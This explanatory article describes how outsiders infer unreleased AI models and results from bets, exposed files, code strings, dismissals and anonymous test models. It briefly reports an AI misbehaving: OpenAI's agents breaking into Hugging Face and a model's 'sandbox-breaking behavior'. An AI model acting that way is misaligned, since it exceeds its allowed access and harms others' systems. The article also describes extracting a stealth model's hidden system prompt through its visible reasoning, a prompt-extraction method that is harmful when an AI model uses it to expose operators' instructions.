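# Detecting leaks about unreleased AI models and results from public signals

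## What counts as a leak and how one can be seen from outside

AI laboratories train models, test them and make discoveries with them before the public knows, and information about this work sometimes gets out early. In early December 2025 a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. They placed the bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, as Rocket Drew reported for The Information, a technology news site.

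The winning traders may have heard the date from someone at OpenAI, or they may have guessed well from the news, and their trades look the same either way. Detecting leaks from public signals means trying to tell such cases apart without access to the laboratory. A leak occurs when non-public information about a model, result or plan reaches people not entitled to it, whether by accident or on purpose. A signal is a publicly observable change that a leak may have caused, such as a price movement, a new job advert or a new line of code. Outsiders rarely see the leak itself, so they have to infer it from the signal.

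### What laboratories keep back

AI labs have stronger models than the ones they sell. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report describing an internal "Model 2" that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, its top model at the time. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Model 2 improved on Mythos by less than Mythos had improved on Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in the year. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release.

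Three months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who described unreleased models "far more powerful" than the public ones. Anonymous testimony is weaker evidence than a company's own report, but some of the unreleased models' output is public. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

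Outsiders cannot use an unreleased model at all, which makes its abilities especially hard for them to assess. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses "internally deployed" only for models that carry out privileged tasks inside a laboratory, whether or not the public can use them too.

The simplest things to leak about an unreleased model are its existence and its release date. A claimed date fits in one sentence and soon proves right or wrong, so a prediction market can easily offer a contract on it.

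Information about a model's capabilities is harder to pass on and much harder to check, because nobody outside the lab can rerun the tests. Even a complete leak of a lab's internal scores might reveal little about what the model can do. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer detected gains in capability.

Research results obtained with an unreleased model are a separate category, and they can affect people with no interest in AI. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that the companies had reported them to the US government. According to The Block's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their AI models found weaknesses in internet cryptography* (2026), the cryptocurrency exchange Binance said the same day that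 it would move stored coins to new addresses. River, a bitcoin firm, was moving about 32,231 bitcoin.

A leak can reveal one of these things without revealing the others. If the December bets were based on a leak, they revealed a date but nothing about what GPT-5.2 could do.

### Leaks and their look-alikes

An official preview is a laboratory's deliberate announcement of a model it has not released. OpenAI gave one on 1 September 2026, when it said that its Astra model would soon be widely available but that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cybersecurity abilities, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In April 2026, Anthropic published test scores for Claude Mythos Preview while withholding it from general release. By the company's figures, the model led on 17 of 18 benchmarks, according to R&D World's *Claude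 Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026). Some of this information had already become public in late March, when a misconfigured content system exposed draft announcements of the model, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). News of Mythos's high scores was a leak in March and a preview in April because Anthropic meant to publish it only the second time.

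A tease is a deliberate hint from the holder of a secret that stops short of stating it. Unlike a leak, a tease is permitted, but outsiders can't see whether permission was given. In late November 2026, a puzzling post on X by an Anthropic security engineer fed speculation about AI and cryptography, according to the German finance site finanzen.net (*Anthropic-Aktie im Aufwind*, 2026). The post was a tease if the company had approved a hint, or a leak if the engineer had let slip a real result without approval. It may also have referred to nothing secret.

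Anticipation is correct guessing from public information. It is the biggest problem for anyone studying bets or prices, because a good guess and inside information lead to the same purchase. Someone who followed the technology press and OpenAI's past releases could have placed the December bets without any inside information.

The last category is the invented rumour, which has no hidden fact behind it. Real cases rarely fit a single category, and the cryptography story of late 2026 mixed several. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote of being "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that AI laboratories were holding back "bombshells" in cryptography, according to the timeline in Novaknown's *Anthropic Didn't Crack Encryption. The NSA's 'Immediately' Rests on a Secret* (2026), an article on a little-known news site. By the weekend, people on social media were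 making a much more specific claim, that a laboratory, usually named as Anthropic, had cracked RSA-2048, an encryption standard that underlies much of the internet.

The rumour was wrong about what Anthropic published on Monday evening. *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* (Tangermann, 2026) explained that the announcement concerned a different family of encryption, designed to withstand quantum computers that do not yet exist. The joint statement of 5 December then broadly supported Aaronson, since the weaknesses it disclosed had nothing to do with Monday's papers. Word that some result existed seems to have leaked without the result itself, and people made up the missing content.

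### From a hidden fact to an alarm

Every method of detecting leaks from outside relies on the same sequence. Someone who knows a hidden fact does something that leaves a public trace. A watcher compares that trace with a baseline, which is the signal expected from public news if nothing had leaked, and raises an alarm if the gap is wide enough. For the December bets, the hidden fact was the release date, the trace was the trades on Polymarket, and the baseline was the amount that people with no inside knowledge would have staked on that date.

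Detection can fail at the first step because a hidden fact may change after it leaks. For example, an employee who knows a model is planned for release on Thursday may bet on that date. If the launch slips to the following week, the employee loses money and the trade looks uninformed.

Most people who know a secret either keep quiet or tell a friend in private, where outsiders can't notice. Leaks between friends that stay private leave no public trace, so no method that starts from traces can find them, and nobody can count them.

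When a leak does leave a trace, it usually shows what someone did but not who did it. Polymarket's trades are recorded on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read, but each trader appears only as a wallet, a pseudonymous account. Copied trades make insiders even harder to identify. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) describes AI bots built to spot patterns of possible insider trading and alert other traders to bet in those markets. One informed purchase can therefore attract many buyers who have no inside information, and a cluster of ten similar wallets may contain one insider or none.

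Careful work most often goes wrong on the baseline. The Block noted that in the first week of December 2026, 9,450 bitcoin that miners had earned in 2009 and 2010 moved for the first time. Owners with early word of broken cryptography might have moved their coins this way, but so might owners who had read the National Security Agency's warning on Wednesday 2 December. The hour each coin moved matters more than the total, because the baseline was close to zero before the warning, and afterwards rushing coins to safer addresses was a normal precaution.

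Anthropic's shares pose the same difficulty. They rose by more than 15% on 30 November, before the company published its papers, but Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, points out that Reuters had already reported the coming announcement that day, citing unnamed sources. Once a news agency publishes a leak, the baseline for later events includes it.

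The final link, the alarm, depends on which accounts the watcher examines. The four December accounts attracted attention because they won. Accounts that bet just as boldly on the wrong week go unreported, so a watcher who examines only winners will overestimate how often suspicious-looking bets succeed.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Any case that a watcher examines ends in one of four ways. The numbers below are invented: 100 model releases, of which 10 leaked.

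| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Leak** | Hit: 8 | Miss: 2 |
| **No leak** | False alarm: 9 | Correct silence: 81 |

The hit rate is the share of real leaks that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of leak-free cases that it flags, 9 of 90, or 10%. The base rate is the share of all cases that contain a leak, 10 of 100, or 10%. A watcher can raise the hit rate by flagging fainter signals, but this also raises the false-alarm rate.

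The likelihood ratio combines the two error rates into a single number, which is how many times more probable a signal is if there was a leak than if there was none. In this example it is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. A ratio of 1 means the signal is equally likely with or without a leak, so it is not evidence of one. Even when the ratio is high, most alarms can be false if the base rate of leaks is low.

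Some of these four quantities are harder to estimate than others. A watcher can estimate the false-alarm rate by checking how often the signal appears in weeks when there was nothing to leak. Estimating the hit rate and the base rate requires a list of real leaks, and any such list includes only the leaks that somebody noticed.

### Who watches, and why

Laboratories look for leaks to protect their secrets, and they have the advantage of already knowing the hidden fact and being able to ask which employees knew it. OpenAI dismissed an employee after an internal investigation into the use of confidential information for bets on prediction markets, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). A laboratory has to keep false alarms very rare because each one is an accusation against an employee.

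Rivals want to know what is coming and how soon. In September 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product, Codex, wrote that Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage while outsiders could not use it. In the same post, reproduced in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), he wrote that work planned for mid-2027 had moved up by about six months. A competitor who learned of such a model early could have moved up its own plans too.

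Traders look for leaks to make money, and they can tolerate far more mistakes than an employer can. Gizmodo's *Tracking Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Turning Into a Business* mentions a brand-new account that bet $30,000 that Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro would fall and reportedly gained $436,759 within hours. Someone who copied bets like that one at the same price would break even by being right about one time in fifteen, so a detector that is usually wrong can still be worth paying for.

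Governments want to protect their own secrets and learn other people's. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) identified 152 suspicious wallets in Polymarket's military markets and warned that militaries and intelligence agencies can observe insider bets as quickly as speculators can. A foreign agency could read bets on a laboratory's plans in the same way. Regulators are not always legally entitled to be told what a laboratory is doing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies an unclear boundary between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" that can let a laboratory use a system in its daily operations and escape the rules altogether.

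Outsiders also try to infer hidden results from government actions. When the National Security Agency urged a faster change of encryption in December 2026, it advised against smaller elliptic curves, which most web connections use to agree on keys. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda took this as a hint that someone had broken those curves. Novaknown objected that the public record did not show it, and the agency's joint statement with two other US bodies described no immediate and widespread threat. The weakness in Valsorda's inference is that an agency might give the same advice out of caution.

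Journalists look for leaks because leaks are news, and unlike most other watchers, they can check a leak by asking the company. After the Mythos drafts came to light, Anthropic confirmed to Fortune that it was testing a new model.

Researchers who study AI risk want to know what laboratories have built because unreleased models help to produce the next ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* gives this as the central reason for public concern, since choices that no outsider can examine affect how fast the systems everyone later uses are developed. Laboratories may well become more secretive. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only 20% expected public release. Participants also named pressures against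 secrecy, including the need to earn money from the models, a culture of boasting, and insiders who leak milestones.

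## How unreleased models and results get out

How a secret gets out largely determines what outsiders learn and whether they see any trace of it before the announcement. Laboratories publish some secrets by accident. Anthropic did this twice within a week at the end of March 2026, once with files meant for its website and once with the code of its programming tool.

### Unpublished files left open

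Many people besides the researchers learn about a model before its launch, because others have to write the announcement and prepare the web page. Anthropic kept such material in a content management system, the software companies use to publish their websites. The system made every uploaded file public unless a user marked it private, and people with some technical knowledge could retrieve files without logging in. Nolan (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that close to 3,000 files that had never appeared on Anthropic's site were accessible this way.

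Quartz credits the Fortune reporter with finding the files. A companion article, Nolan (2026), *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, names Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge as security researchers who separately located and reviewed the documents. Pauwels, whom Fortune had asked to assess the material, supplied the figure of 3,000. One file was a draft announcement laid out as a web page, with headings and a publication date, which made it look like part of a real launch plan. Fortune told Anthropic about the files on 26 March, and the company closed public access to them.

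In the draft, Anthropic called the model both Claude Mythos and Capybara and placed it in a new tier above Opus, until then its most capable line. Anthropic claimed the model had "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 in tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. It wrote that it had finished training the model and would give it first to a small group of customers, so they could strengthen their software before attackers had similar tools. The model was expensive to run, and the draft contained no date for a general release.

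Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model with early customers, and blamed "human error" in configuring the system. It denied that Claude or its other AI tools had caused the mistake, and said that the files did not involve customer data, core infrastructure or security architecture. Its statement contained no test scores, so for a short time outsiders' only evidence of the model's ability was a marketing draft. The scores that Anthropic published in April supported the draft.

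Fortune's story came out at most a few weeks before the official preview. Apple made a similar mistake in 2018, when a public file on its website gave outsiders only a few hours' notice of new iPhone names. The Anthropic files may have been public for some time before Fortune looked, and Nolan points out that AI coding tools make such material much easier to find. So a well-timed bet on Mythos before 26 March would not point to an employee, since a stranger could have read the draft.

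### Code shipped by mistake

Software that customers download often contains support for features or models the company hasn't announced. Companies usually compress the code so that people can hardly read it, but at the end of March 2026 Anthropic shipped its programming tool, Claude Code, with a source map, a file that lets developers turn the compressed code back into readable code. Anthropic's build software generates this file unless an engineer turns the setting off, according to *How Basic Oversights Exposed Anthropic's Secrets* (Ng, 2026). The security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the file, and by the morning of 31 March thousands of developers were studying copies of the code.

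The package exposed about 512,000 lines of code in 1,906 files. This code was the harness, the software around the model that instructs it in using other programs and limits its behaviour. The package did not include the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, judged this potentially more damaging than the Mythos draft, because a competitor could study the harness to improve its own product.

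Developers found an unannounced background agent called KAIROS in the code, and Paz found further evidence there of a model named Capybara. Paz also predicted that Anthropic would sell a fast and a slow version of the model. News of a code leak easily mixes guesses like this with what is in the code. Even a feature that is in the code may reach customers much later or never.

Anthropic confirmed that "some internal source code" had leaked and called it a packaging mistake, not a security breach. Paz thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release checks, which Anthropic denied. The company then sent copyright demands that affected more than 8,000 online copies. Such demands suggest that a leak is real, because a company has little reason to claim copyright in a forgery. Anthropic had already exposed the original code of an early version of Claude Code in February 2025.

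### Employees and reporters

Employees know things that no draft announcement contains, such as how the laboratory built a model and what their colleagues think of it. When they talk to reporters, the public sees an article that cites unnamed people. The article may come out only hours ahead of the news, as when Reuters reported Anthropic's cryptography announcement on 30 November 2026. It may also describe something the company never announces, as could happen with the powerful models that Mills's sources described. Other employees bet on what they know instead of talking to reporters.

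Readers cannot question an unnamed source, so they depend on the reporter to have checked the story. They sometimes look for confirmation in what the laboratory does next, and firing someone seems to confirm the story. In 2024 OpenAI fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, accusing them of leaking internal information. RBC-Ukraine's *Новий скандал в OpenAI* mentioned their case when the company fired three more in 2026.

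OpenAI announced those later dismissals, of Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October. All three had worked on making its models safe. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The reports did not identify the information or the organisation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

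The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, without details or anything in writing, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, and objected that "talking to METR was my job". He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) also reported that Balesni denied leaking intellectual property.

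On 9 October OpenAI replied that it had not dismissed the three researchers for raising safety concerns, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" they had published. The statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, does not describe the breach. Outsiders therefore cannot check the company's claim, and the researchers, who say they were never given the details, cannot publicly answer it.

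Rumours connected the three to an article in The Information about new OpenAI model designs that are harder to monitor. They denied being its source, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI had dismissed people for mishandling information, but no public evidence connects the dismissals to the article, so they aren't proof of who talked to the press.

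### Testers, customers and advisers

Laboratories also show unreleased work to outsiders on purpose. Anthropic was already testing Mythos with customers when the draft came to light. The exposed files also described a private retreat in England where the heads of European companies were to try unreleased Claude capabilities. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI afterwards let METR staff and an employee of Redwood Research, another safety group, work in its offices for six days, and METR then published a report.

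Outsiders with this kind of access can describe a model's abilities from experience, but they have usually promised confidentiality, and some keep a secret for weeks. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI's models produced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underpins particle physics, has sound foundations. OpenAI waited for a version that a computer could check, finished it on 16 October and announced the result on 26 October, 47 days after the original proof.

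Some physicists apparently knew what OpenAI had before the announcement. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, describes a week-long programme on AI and particle theory held shortly beforehand. Its writer inferred that certain participants must have known and been unable to discuss it. The post doesn't mention any of them giving a hint.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI published the claim but gave the 1,147-page proof to five physicists, who said they wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it. A leak from that group could still reveal the method. Government officials can also learn of results early. OpenAI and Anthropic told them about weaknesses in cryptography before telling the public.

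### Theft and intrusion

An intruder who steals information from a lab has reason to keep quiet, and the lab may not notice the theft or may prefer not to disclose it. Outsiders often learn of an intrusion only if someone discloses it, so they usually cannot tell how long before an announcement the thief had the information.

Thezvi's newsletter *AI #192* reported in October 2026 that red teamers, security specialists who attack systems to find weaknesses, had got into Anthropic's internal messaging service, Slack, through flaws at third parties. A hostile intruder with the same access might have read about release dates, test results and methods, including staff's doubts about them. The red teamers' success proves that this route existed, but not that a thief had used it.

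The same newsletter lists a case of fraudulent distillation through a flaw in OpenAI's API that has since been fixed. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can copy some of the original model's abilities. It requires querying the original, so it mainly threatens models that customers can already use.

### Unpublished research that reaches a laboratory

Information can also flow into an AI company. In September 2026, outside researchers twice questioned whether a company had benefited from their unpublished results, and both times they had been using the company's AI tools.

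One dispute concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been studying whether such equations can produce infinite speeds, known as a blowup. On 15 August they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations, which leave out internal friction, by applying a smooth outside force to the fluid. They had not published the result when rumours began to spread.

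OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. On 1 September its researchers heard that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics questions that each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI had a new internal model work on all the problems that were still open. About 10,000 AI agents found a Navier–Stokes blowup on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. Buckmaster and Alpöge announced their Euler result on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its own result the next day.

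OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was "curious if ours could do it too", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The rumour was wrong in an important detail, because the pair had solved the Euler problem but not yet Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says it learned this only when it contacted them after finishing its own proof. The rumour was still useful to OpenAI because it suggested that AI models might now be able to solve problems of this kind. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reported a warning from the mathematician Terence Tao that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas if a rumour can set off so much computing effort.

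The two sides disagree about whether the method also leaked. Buckmaster learned on 6 September that OpenAI's proof also used an outside force, and called this "a bright red flag" because almost nobody else he knew of was working that way. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* also found the two approaches to Navier–Stokes similar. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, denied using the pair's prompts or proofs. He added that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem by entirely different means, and OpenAI says this solution used no outside force.

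The shared method is weaker evidence of a leak than it looks. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed the approach, and OpenAI's agents could search a stored copy of the internet, so they might have found it in published work. OpenAI also says it gave separate groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, including the two that its forced proof settled. Comparing the proofs may not show whether there was a leak. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's written proof did not match the computer-checked version, and OpenAI said its models might have produced two distinct proofs.

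Buckmaster had also put drafts into OpenAI's Codex throughout the project. OpenAI first said that nobody had looked at the pair's data, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use had helped improve its models. A day later, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, it told The New York Times that Buckmaster's prompts over the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training. Those two months include the August breakthrough but not the whole project. Buckmaster said that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data and that he was not accusing anyone.

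They also argued over credit. Buckmaster alleged that Bubeck had twice pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement recognising the pair's priority, and it has since credited them with the forced Euler result.

Anthropic faced similar questions after announcing on 23 September that about 950 Claude agents had searched gene databases for 21 hours and found a new system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system pairs an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA with a repeating stretch of DNA, and resembles CRISPR, which scientists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that his team had studied the same systems for four years and had shared unpublished drafts about them with Claude.

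The New York Times reviewed messages and figures that seem to show that Mestre's team used Claude extensively in this research, according to its article *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026). This supports Mestre's claim that he shared the work, but does not show that anyone at Anthropic used it. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic also acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claimed as new only the link to the repeating DNA. Mestre says that his team had found the link more than a year earlier.

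Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, and told CNN that scientists had probably guided the search with more prior knowledge than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* also quotes Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist, who noted that four of the six authors were senior specialists in the field. Mestre's findings were also known outside Copenhagen. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many researchers knew of the systems, and a company had filed a patent application covering the enzymes in 2023. People at Anthropic could have heard of the systems without reading anything Mestre typed into Claude.

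A laboratory that learned something from a user's drafts might have been entitled to the information. *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research* (Im, 2026) explains that a company's terms of service may allow it to keep what users type for internal purposes. Trade secret law may not help researchers if a court decides that they gave up secrecy by entering their work into an AI tool. Copyright protects a draft's wording but not its ideas, which are what a competing laboratory would want.

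The channels differ in what they reveal, how far a watcher can trust it and which signals might show up in public.

| Channel | What it tends to reveal | Reliability of the content | Public signal that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed files | Capability claims and launch plans, sometimes a date | High for the company's intentions, lower for test scores in a marketing draft | The files themselves, or bets and trades by people who read them |
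| Code shipped by mistake | Method, names and unannounced features, seldom a date | High for what is in the code, low for whether or when it will launch | New versions of public software, copyright demands |
| Employees and reporters | Date, capability or method | Depends on the source and on the reporter's checks | Articles citing unnamed people, well-timed bets, dismissals |
| Testers, customers and advisers | Capability, and method when they hold the work itself | High at first hand, lower once others retell it | Often none, occasionally hints or trades |
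| Theft and intrusion | Potentially date, capability and method together | High if the material is genuine | Usually none until someone discloses the intrusion |
| Research reaching a laboratory | That a result exists, sometimes the method | Low for rumours, high for drafts | Rumours, then similar results announced close together |

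## Traces in software and anonymous test models

Before customers can use a new model, many pieces of software must include its name. A program that calls a model sends an identifier, such as "gpt-6.2-astra", which the company's servers use to choose which model answers. Engineers have to add this identifier to the company's apps, developer libraries, documentation and price list before launch. Cloud companies that resell the model also have to prepare material for customers. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, for example, has a guide to using Anthropic's models with usage limits, installation commands and sample code. Companies have to write and test such material before the announcement, and much of it sits on systems that the public can reach.

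### Comparing versions

Watchers save each version of an app, web page or library. They unpack each new version, extract the readable text and use a program to list the lines that weren't in the previous one. Most new lines are routine, so they search for anything that looks like a model name, and then for prices, limits or menu entries attached to it. A company can switch on a hidden feature from its servers, so a name may be in customers' copies of an app for weeks before the feature is switched on.

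Other technology companies have the same problem. AppleInsider's *How Apple leaked product plans and even a video in a beta* (2026) traced a series of confirmed rumours to one mistake Apple had been making in macOS for years.

A new string shows that somebody typed a name into a file, but the model may not exist. The name may be a placeholder that engineers use until the marketing staff choose one. The Decoder noted, for example, that Anthropic's two exposed drafts of the Mythos announcement differed only in the model's name. A company may also cancel a model and leave its name in the code, and a company that knows people read its code could easily plant a false name.

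What a model's name indicates depends on where it appears. A name in an app's code may refer to a plan, while one in a usage record suggests that a model has already answered a request. A name on another company's cloud service suggests that both companies have started preparing. Most of these traces reach the public as screenshots, which are easy to forge, so matching reports from unconnected users are much stronger evidence than a single image.

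### Three traces from 2026

In early November 2026 several users of OpenAI's Codex found "gpt-6.2-astra" in their usage statistics. The records came mainly from 31 October, and in one account the new label made up 19.8% of model use, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 下一代 GPT-6.2 Astra 正灰度测试，Codex 用量统计中已单独列出* (2026). TestingCatalog, a site that reports on unreleased features, published the finding on 2 November and suggested that OpenAI was sending some users' requests to the new model while still showing them the old name. OpenAI had not announced the model or added it to its public catalogue.

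Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. This was 17 days after the name appeared in usage records and 15 days after the first news story. The leaked name was correct, but other details circulating at the time were less reliable. EconoTimes' *Codex Usage Records Surface ‘gpt-6.2-astra’ Identifier* (2026) described a possible line-up of Astra, Sol and a cybersecurity model called Cyber, but OpenAI launched only Astra and Sol that day.

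By November, even someone who had never seen the label could reasonably have guessed that OpenAI would release another model within weeks. The company had released its GPT-5.6 models in July, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*, and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Hall's (2026) *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. The label added the new model's name and some evidence that it was already running.

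The second case is harder to interpret. On 24 May 2026, Mint's *Why Mythos could be launching sooner than you think?* cited a TestingCatalog report that "claude-mythos-1-preview" had appeared in Anthropic's source code and in the interface of Claude Security, its tool for finding software flaws. Traces had also appeared on Google Cloud and AWS, and some users had seen "Mythos 1" in Claude itself. Sixteen days later, on 9 June, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

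Watchers who expected a wider release correctly predicted the timing but not the name. They may have been right by luck, because the label could have referred to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had been sharing with selected partners since April. Anthropic had also said publicly that it planned a general release once its safeguards were strong enough.

The third trace is a hidden "Mythos 5.5" identifier that IT之家 reported in the code of Anthropic's website. IT之家 also mentioned users who believed that Anthropic was passing their Opus 5.5 requests to an unannounced Fable 5.5. By 5 December, Anthropic had released neither Mythos 5.5 nor Fable 5.5. It had instead released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 10 November 2026). Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 were already on sale, so an engineer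 may have added a matching entry for Mythos. The label could also belong to a model still to come.

A new Fable did arrive soon after the rumour, but anyone could have predicted that from Anthropic's earlier release dates. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the same day Birchler (2026) published *Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are here*. If the company kept its pace, the next version would come ten to twelve weeks after Fable 5.1.

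### Unreleased models under code names

Laboratories also let the public use unreleased models without revealing who made them. On a comparison site such as LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, sees two unlabelled replies and votes for the better one, and the site ranks models by the votes. OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach many companies' models through one interface, lists *Ox Alpha* as a "stealth model" from a provider that chose to stay anonymous during the preview. The laboratory wants people to find the model, so its existence is not a leak, but the maker's name is secret.

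Anonymous testing gives companies feedback on real work before launch, and Hindustan Times' *Mystery AI model Ox Alpha draws developers with free access* suggests that it also gives them more freedom to experiment. It is good publicity too. A mysterious code name and free use attract foreign developers who would not try a model from a Chinese company they barely know, according to 极客公园's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026). In spring 2026, a video model called HappyHorse reached the top of a public ranking with no company's name attached, and Alibaba claimed it a few days later.

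The dates for three of the year's anonymous models on OpenRouter can be compared. Those for the first two come from The Tribune's *Mystery AI model revealed to be Xiaomi’s* and those for the last from Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026).

| Code name | Appeared | Maker and model | Time until the maker confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony Alpha | February 2026 | Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), GLM-5 | 5 days |
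| Hunter Alpha | 11 March 2026 | Xiaomi, MiMo-V2-Pro | 7 days |
| Ox Alpha | 20 August 2026 | Z.ai, GLM-5.3-Flash | 7 days |

### How outsiders guess the maker

An obvious way to identify an anonymous model is to ask it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) did this on Chatbot Arena with prompts such as "Who are you?" and matched 64 private models to 10 providers. Another 14, with code names such as "kiwi" and "pegasus", remained unidentified. These answers can be wrong, because a model trained partly on another model's text may give that model's name.

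Companies can also instruct a model to conceal its origin. DEJAN's *Ox Alpha is GLM* describes a way to read such an instruction. The investigators asked Ox Alpha how many words the previous message contained, and the model's visible reasoning reproduced its system prompt, the hidden text a service supplies before the user types anything. The prompt instructed the model to identify itself only as "ox-alpha", from an undisclosed organisation. This explained why direct questions about its origin failed but did not identify its maker.

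The tokenizer, which cuts text into the short pieces (tokens) that a model processes, gave investigators a better clue. Different model families usually cut the same text differently. Services report how many tokens each request used, so anyone can send the same passage to two models and compare the counts. 量子位's *匿名牛来大模型被扒出智谱血缘，也有人怀疑Cursor拿开源GLM训的* (2026) reported such a test with a passage of mixed Chinese, English, code and emoji. The passage used 68 tokens on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and 143 on Ox Alpha. Testers found a similar, constant gap across 25 different prompts, which suggested that the two models shared a tokenizer and that a hidden system prompt added about 75 tokens to every request to Ox Alpha.

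Later tests produced higher scores. IBTimes Australia's *Mystery AI Model 'Ox Alpha' Draws Developers With Free Access* cites a match on 30 of 30 probes, and 24 Канал's *Тепер ми знаємо, хто стояв за вірусною ШІ-моделлю Ox Alpha* (2026) cites a match on 95 of 95. Two models with the same tokenizer will agree on nearly every probe, so the matches are not independent evidence, and those after the first few dozen add very little.

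Investigators also sent faulty requests and studied the errors. Ox Alpha returned error code 1214, which GLM models also used, and processed video the same way as an earlier GLM model. Error messages come from the software that runs a model, and other companies may use the same software. Some of Ox Alpha's errors had also appeared in Alibaba's Qwen models.

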